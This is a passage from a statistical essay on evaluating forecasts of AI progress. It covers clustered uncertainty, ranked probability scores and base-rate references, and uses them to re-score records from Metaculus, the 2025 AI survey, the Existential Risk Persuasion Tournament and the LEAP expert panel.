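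The permutation test needs the same change. The evaluator swaps the whole set of forecasts for one benchmark with the set for another, keeping the thresholds in order. If the 40 questions in family B came from four benchmarks, there would be only 24 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.04, well above 0.005.

The bootstrap is also unreliable when there are few clusters. For mathematics problems from ten templates, Qiu found that nominal 95% intervals made by resampling templates contained the true score 85% of the time. For coding tasks, the figure was 91% with eight software projects, 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one. With one project, every new sample is identical to the original, so the interval has no width.

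The alternatives all need extra assumptions or data:

- Qiu multiplied the ordinary standard error by the square root of a design effect estimated from other results. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for a model's average success rate, even with one software project. It was less reliable for the chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%.
- The wild cluster bootstrap randomly reverses the signs of whole clusters' errors. *Randomization Inference* (2024) notes that its known guarantees with few clusters require the clusters to be quite similar, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) reports that it gets worse as clusters become fewer and less alike.
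- *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that includes the clusters, since intervals based on a normal approximation fail in small evaluations even with clustered standard errors.

A simple sign test is sometimes enough. Żatuchin (2026), in *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, fixed forecasts of which brands a Gemini model would name, then scored them on 648 yes/no outcomes from only nine groups of related questions. The forecasts beat each of three simple baselines in all nine groups. If neither the forecasts nor a given baseline were better, each group would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of all nine favouring the same one would be 2/2⁹, or 0.0039. With five groups, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so even winning in every group wouldn't reach the usual 5% level.

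### Scoring nested thresholds as one forecast

Another way to handle nested thresholds is to treat all the questions about one benchmark result as a single forecast. If Pⱼ is the probability of reaching threshold j, and yⱼ is 1 if the benchmark reached it and 0 if it didn't, the ranked probability score is

RPS = Σ (Pⱼ − yⱼ)².

The ranked probability score is the sum of the Brier scores over the thresholds. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research uses their average instead, which runs from 0 to 1. With one threshold, both equal the ordinary Brier score.

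Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the best score on a benchmark will reach 50%, a 50% chance that it will reach 70% and a 10% chance that it will reach 90%. If the best score is 75%, the ranked probability score is 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.30. Twenty benchmarks then provide 20 ranked probability scores to average, which makes the sample size much clearer than reporting 200 questions. But results from the same release can still be correlated.

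Mason objects that this score can favour a forecast that gave a lower probability to the band containing the result. Suppose one forecaster gives a 48% chance of passing a lower threshold and 15% of passing a higher one, while another gives 50% and 5%. If the result passes neither, the first forecaster gave the correct band a higher probability (52% against 50%) but has a slightly worse score (0.2529 against 0.2525). For milestones this ranking seems reasonable, because the second forecaster was much more accurate about the higher threshold.

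The skill version divides by the ranked probability score of a reference forecast, and Hamill and Juras expect it to have the same pooling problem as the Brier skill score. The three-threshold example shows why. If the thresholds belong to families A, B and C, a reference that uses the family base rates of 90%, 50% and 5% scores 0.2625, and the forecaster's skill against it is −0.14. A reference that uses the overall rate of 31% for every threshold scores 1.048, and the same forecaster's skill against it is 0.71. This second reference is also incoherent as a forecast of one result, because equal chances of scoring at least 50% and at least 90% leave no chance of a score in between.

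Using the distribution of final scores across all benchmarks would fix the incoherence but not the inflation, so the reference still needs separate probabilities for each type of benchmark and horizon. Dividing by the reference's score also creates an incentive to misreport, which combining thresholds doesn't remove. The Joint Working Group lists the skill version as strictly proper, but with two categories it is identical to the Brier skill score, which the group says is not strictly proper.

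### How rare events limit precision

Family C has 120 questions and a base rate of 5%. If that is the true rate and the questions are independent, the expected number of yes outcomes is 6, with a standard deviation of √(120 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.4. Either 4 or 8 yes outcomes would be unremarkable, but going from 4 to 8 would raise the observed base rate from 3.3% to 6.7% and nearly double the reference's Brier score, from 0.032 to 0.062.

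Correlation makes this worse. With ten questions on each benchmark and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation rises from 2.4 to 5.6, almost as large as the expected number.

A base rate from earlier questions is also uncertain, but this matters little. If the true rate is 5% and the reference forecast is 7%, its expected Brier score is 0.0004 higher than if it were 5%, an increase of less than 1%. Most of the uncertainty comes from having few yes outcomes in the evaluation, and a better reference can't remove it.

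The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research says that the Brier skill score needs larger samples for rarer events. Estimating a base rate with a standard error of a fifth of its value takes about 25 independent questions if the rate is 50% and 475 if it is 5%. Detecting a small amount of skill also takes many questions. If the forecaster in the running example kept the same average advantage over the family base rates, the 95% interval would exclude zero only after about 720 independent questions. With the design effect of 5.5, it would take nearly 4,000 questions on about 400 benchmarks.

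### What to publish

The most useful thing an evaluator can publish is a file with one row per question. Each row should give the exact question, benchmark, threshold, opening date and deadline; the forecast and its date; the outcome and its source; and the family and reference probability. A reader can then recompute every score, try different families and resample whole benchmarks.

If the individual forecasts are private, readers can still recompute skill against the observed base rates from each family's number of questions, number of yes outcomes and mean Brier score, but these figures aren't enough to recompute the error bars. Miller recommends printing the number of clusters and the standard error beside the number of questions, and reporting a separate standard error for each difference between models.

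The accompanying text should also state:

- the formula for the score and any weights given to families
- which data the reference base rates came from, and whether each question's own outcome was left out
- when the evaluator fixed the families, and any changes made after outcomes were known
- which questions were removed, and how missing or updated forecasts were handled
- what the clusters were, how many times they were resampled, and what the null forecasts scored

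## Re-scoring published records of AI forecasts

Most published records of AI forecasts give an average Brier score or a list of median forecasts and results. Few give the forecasts and outcome for each question. No published skill score for AI milestones appears to use family base rates as its reference. Kevin Murphy's comparison on ForecastBench used a base rate for each type of question, but that benchmark isn't limited to AI. Readers can still often work out how much a published result depends on the reference forecast.

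### Metaculus's 2023 review

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed all the resolved questions in its AI categories. They included 64 yes/no questions, on which 2,052 users had made 10,497 forecasts. The Community Prediction, a time-weighted median of users' forecasts, had an average Brier score of 0.207. The Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result towards 0% or 100%, scored 0.182. A constant 50% forecast would score 0.25. Metaculus compared both scores with this benchmark to rebut a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance", which was based on a score of 0.237 for a smaller set of questions.

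The review doesn't state how many of the 64 questions resolved yes, and the skill scores depend heavily on that number:

| Share resolving yes | Brier score of the base rate | Skill of the Community Prediction | Skill of the Metaculus Prediction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.16 | −0.29 | −0.14 |

The Community Prediction beats the observed base rate only if between 19 and 45 of the 64 questions resolved yes. For the Metaculus Prediction, the range is 16 to 48.

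The share could be low, judging by older Metaculus questions. By July 2021, Metaculus had resolved 41 questions about whether an AI development would occur by a stated date, all with horizons of less than a year. Eleven of the developments occurred. A quarter of the way through each question's life, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.203, while a constant forecast of 27%, the base rate, would have scored 0.196. The Community Prediction's skill relative to the base rate was −0.03, or −0.01 after correcting for the base rate being calculated from the same questions. Relative to a constant 50% forecast, its skill was 0.19.

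The forecasters may still have been able to tell likely developments from unlikely ones. Their probabilities implied that about 17.5 of the 41 developments would occur, so they were 16 percentage points too high on average. Lowering every forecast by 16 points would have improved the Brier score to about 0.178 and the skill to 0.09, although a skill of 0.09 on 41 questions could easily be luck.

The 64 questions in the 2023 review are less uniform. They cover capabilities, but also funding for AI companies, new laws, export bans and the popularity of research fields. If half of them belonged to a family with a 60% base rate and half to a family with a 20% base rate, the overall rate would be 40%. The Community Prediction would then have a pooled skill score of 0.14 and a stratified skill score slightly below zero.

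### What Metaculus's simulation tests

Metaculus also simulated the scores a perfectly calibrated forecaster could expect. It treated each question's average Community Prediction as the true probability, drew 64 independent outcomes, calculated the Brier score and repeated this many times. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than the real score of 0.207. Metaculus concluded that the real score was compatible with perfect calibration, since even a calibrated forecaster expects to score worse than 0.207 on any question with a true probability between 30% and 70%.

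This is a fair defence against the charge of poor calibration, but a forecaster without skill could pass the same test. If the base rate were 40% and someone stated 40% on all 64 questions, the simulated scores would average 0.24, and so would the forecaster's real score. The simulation also treats the questions as independent, although some depend on the same model releases. Allowing for that would make poor calibration even harder to detect.

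### Base rates by category and lead time

The closest thing to a published family reference comes from Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*. For each Metaculus category, Grilo forecast new questions using Laplace's rule of succession,

(s + 1)/(n + 2),

where s is the number of earlier questions that resolved yes out of n. This is the shrinkage formula with an average of 50% and two imaginary extra questions. It scored 0.248 in the AI categories, which would give the Community Prediction's 0.207 a skill of 0.17. The comparison is approximate because Grilo left out questions that belonged to groups.

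Laplace's rule is an easy reference to beat in small categories because it starts at 50%. Over the first five questions in a category with a true base rate of 20%, its expected Brier score is 0.210. Someone who forecast 20% every time would have an expected score of 0.16 and appear to have a skill of 0.24. Metaculus's categories also group questions by topic, so they mix easy thresholds with hard ones. Grilo's result therefore can't show how forecasters would have done against the base rates of milestone families.

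A base-rate score can help test whether AI is harder to forecast than other subjects. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that Metaculus's scores were worse on AI than on average. Laplace's rule scored almost the same on AI questions as on all questions (0.247), so there is little reason to attribute the gap to a difference in base rates.

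Grilo also tabulated Metaculus's scores by time before resolution. On AI questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.198 at resolution, 0.205 a month earlier, 0.240 six months earlier and 0.254 a year earlier. These scores cover different sets of questions, because each lead time includes only questions that were open long enough. There were 46 questions at resolution but 13 a year before.

Questions that stay open longer also tend to resolve yes less often. Across all Metaculus questions, Grilo found a correlation of −0.129 between a question's lifespan and a yes outcome. Since low base rates make low Brier scores easier to get, skill may fall faster with lead time than the raw scores suggest. If the base rate were 45% for the questions scored at resolution and 30% for those scored a year earlier, the Community Prediction's skill relative to the base rate would drop from 0.20 to −0.21.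 Its skill relative to a constant 50% forecast would drop only from 0.21 to −0.02.

The Metaculus Prediction's score on AI questions was better a year before resolution (0.107) than at resolution (0.128). This could reflect good long-range forecasting or a set of questions that mostly resolved no. A score of 0.107 corresponds to a skill score of 0.18 if two of the 13 questions resolved yes, but −0.51 if only one did.

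### Turning a number into threshold questions

Many AI forecasts concern a number, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year. A full probability distribution for that number also answers every possible threshold question about it. Metaculus used this fact to score 88 numerical AI questions with the continuous ranked probability score. After rescaling each question's range to run from 0 to 1, the score is

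CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than x, o is the result, and the last term is 1 if o ≤ x and 0 otherwise. It is the average Brier score over all thresholds in the range.

The Community Prediction scored 0.096. The reference, which treated all values in the range as equally likely, scored 0.172, so the skill was 0.44. Metaculus concluded that its forecasters did better on numerical questions than on yes/no ones. But the reference depends on the range the question writer chose. Suppose someone confidently forecasts 60 and the result is 50. The skill is −0.20 if the range is 0 to 100 but 0.66 if it is 0 to 200, because the wider range adds many thresholds that the forecaster easily gets right and on which the reference scores poorly. The 0.44 is therefore not comparable with the 0.17 for yes/no questions.

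Surveys usually collect only a few points of the distribution. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey that asks 339 experts for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert's 25th percentile was 9% and the median forecast was 18%. These answers imply a 75% chance of at least 9% and a 50% chance of at least 18%, and a straight line between those points gives a 67% chance of at least 12%. Hard milestones usually lie in the upper tail, and any threshold above the 75th percentile requires an assumption about the tail's shape.

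To find a panel's average probability of passing a threshold, an evaluator has to average the experts' whole distributions, as Murphy and colleagues do in their charts, rather than count the experts whose median passes it. In the same survey, 23% of experts had a median forecast of at least 90% on FrontierMath by 2030. Those experts each gave that result a chance of at least 50%, and the rest each gave it less than 50%, so the panel's average probability could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

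### How the choice of thresholds decides the score

Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey reported mainly median forecasts. A median gives the forecast probability at only one threshold, the median itself, where it is 50%. The squared error at that threshold is 0.25 whatever the outcome. To score the forecasts at any other threshold, an evaluator has to assume how uncertain the forecasters were.

Suppose each median was the centre of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. For three of the benchmarks, that gives these probabilities of reaching three thresholds by the end of 2025:

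| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Reaching 40% | Reaching 70% | Reaching 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 93% | 30% | 3% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 91% | 25% | 2% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 50% | 2% | 0% |

(SWE-Bench Verified is missing because OpenAI's o3 model had taken the best score to 71.7% while the survey was still open.)

All three benchmarks reached 40%, two reached 70% and none reached 90%. If an evaluator asks only about 40% and 90%, the six questions have a base rate of 50% and the forecasts have a pooled skill score of 0.82. If the evaluator asks only about 70%, the base rate is 67% and the skill score is −0.58. Across all nine questions, the pooled skill score is 0.41. The stratified score, which uses a separate base rate for each threshold, is −0.98 because the base rates for 40% and 90%, calculated in hindsight, match the outcomes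 exactly and only the 70% base rate has any error.

These scores show how much freedom the evaluator has in choosing thresholds. Thresholds far from the plausible range raise the pooled score, while those near the result expose small errors. Fixing the thresholds before the results are known, or averaging over the whole range, removes most of that freedom. None of the scores reliably measures the forecasters' ability, since three results determine all nine outcomes and the 15-point spread is invented.

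### What the 2025 survey shows without thresholds

Evaluators can also compare the numerical forecasts with the results directly. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts missed by an average of 10 points, while a forecast of no change from the scores at the start of the survey would have missed by 40. By this measure, Epoch AI's conclusion that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks is reasonable, although a forecast of no progress in 2025 was an easy baseline to beat.

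The forecasters were better at predicting the general pace of progress than at predicting which benchmarks would advance most. They expected the smallest gain, 27 points, on Cybench, which gained 47. They expected SWE-Bench Verified to gain 33 points, and it gained 26. A forecast that added the average gain of 40 points to every starting score would have missed by 8 points on average, less than the median forecasts did. It isn't a fair reference, because nobody knew that average in advance, but its smaller error suggests the survey provides little evidence of skill at distinguishing between benchmarks.

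Some participants also gave 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 intervals (81%) contained the result, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. However, the intervals are not independent tests of calibration, because all 684 concern the same five results. The share containing the result ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-Bench Verified. For the combined revenue of three AI companies, it was only 58%.

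Participants are hard to compare because they answered at different times. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 who answered before o3. Later participants had an advantage because o3 had raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

The AI Futures Project says the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that AI is on track to match humans at every cognitive task by 2030, the forecasters' median date. One reason to doubt this is that survey participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

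### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, covering energy, weapons and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred:

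| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Result on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Result on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

As answers to four yes/no questions, these forecasts have Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both much worse than a constant forecast of 50% would get. But all four questions resolve yes because their thresholds are the results that AI systems achieved. If the evaluator added four harder questions for each outcome, all of which resolved no, and the superforecasters gave each a 2% chance, their Brier score would improve to 0.164 and their pooled skill score would be −0.03, even though their original forecasts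 were the same.

The difference between the two groups doesn't depend on the reference. The experts gave the four outcomes about 2.8 times as much probability as the superforecasters did (geometric average), a gain of 1.5 bits per question. But the comparison covers only four questions, all on topics where progress was surprisingly fast, so any group that expected faster progress would have scored better. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

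The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual participants did not beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change. This result depends heavily on the mix of questions, and the institute attributes it partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. In families of questions with low base rates, persistence scores almost as well as climatology. But on the four AI outcomes, a forecast of 0% would have scored 1, and both groups of forecasters did better than that.

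Pooling subjects also combines errors in opposite directions. Participants expected too little progress in AI but too much in green technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. A single score for all 38 questions is therefore a poor measure of accuracy on either subject. The institute's summary doesn't include the separate figures needed to correct this.

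### Early results from the expert panel

LEAP began in June 2025, and no accuracy score for the whole panel seems to have appeared by October 2026. There are two comparisons on individual benchmarks. For the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%, the level the same experts expected for 2030.

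That gap is smaller than it looks. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14% corresponds to about two. On a set this small, thresholds of 28%, 30% and 33% are equivalent because each requires five correct answers.

The second comparison concerns METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A yes/no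 question with a 3-hour threshold would therefore have resolved yes, while one with a 3.5-hour threshold would still have been open.

Early resolutions of this kind give a biased sample. A question can resolve yes as soon as a benchmark threshold is passed, but it can't resolve no until its deadline. If milestones with one-year deadlines each have a 3% chance of being reached in any month, 17% will have resolved yes after six months and none will have resolved no. The base rate among the resolved questions is 100%, although only 31% of all the questions will eventually resolve yes. The institute may well be right to suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress, but counting only the thresholds already passed would make almost any panel look too pessimistic.

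### How far each record supports a correction

| Record | Resolved questions | Published comparison | Correction with family base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2023 review | 64 yes/no, 88 numerical | Constant 50%; all values equally likely | Not possible without the yes outcomes in each family |
| Metaculus, AI developments to July 2021 | 41 yes/no | Constant 50% | Possible if all 41 form one family; skill about zero |
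| Existential risk tournament | 38 | No change; recent trend; members of the public | Not possible from the summary |
| 2025 AI survey | 5 benchmarks, 3 risk ratings, 2 social measures | Other participants | Not possible from medians alone |
| LEAP | Too few for a panel score | None | Too early |

Metaculus's AI forecasts were better than a constant 50%, but it is unclear whether they were better than the base rate. Neither the tournament's finding that experts expected more AI progress than superforecasters did nor the size of the errors in the 2025 survey needs correction. Forecasts of human-level AI are further from being tested. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration.

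Publishing enough data for readers to correct the scores is not especially difficult. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a now-closed crowd-forecasting programme on geopolitics, technology and policy, left an archive of 298 scored questions that shows how each one resolved and how the crowd's forecast changed over time. Its leaderboards use relative Brier scores, which can't show whether anyone beat climatology. But a reader could pick out the technology questions, group them into families and calculate the missing climatology reference.
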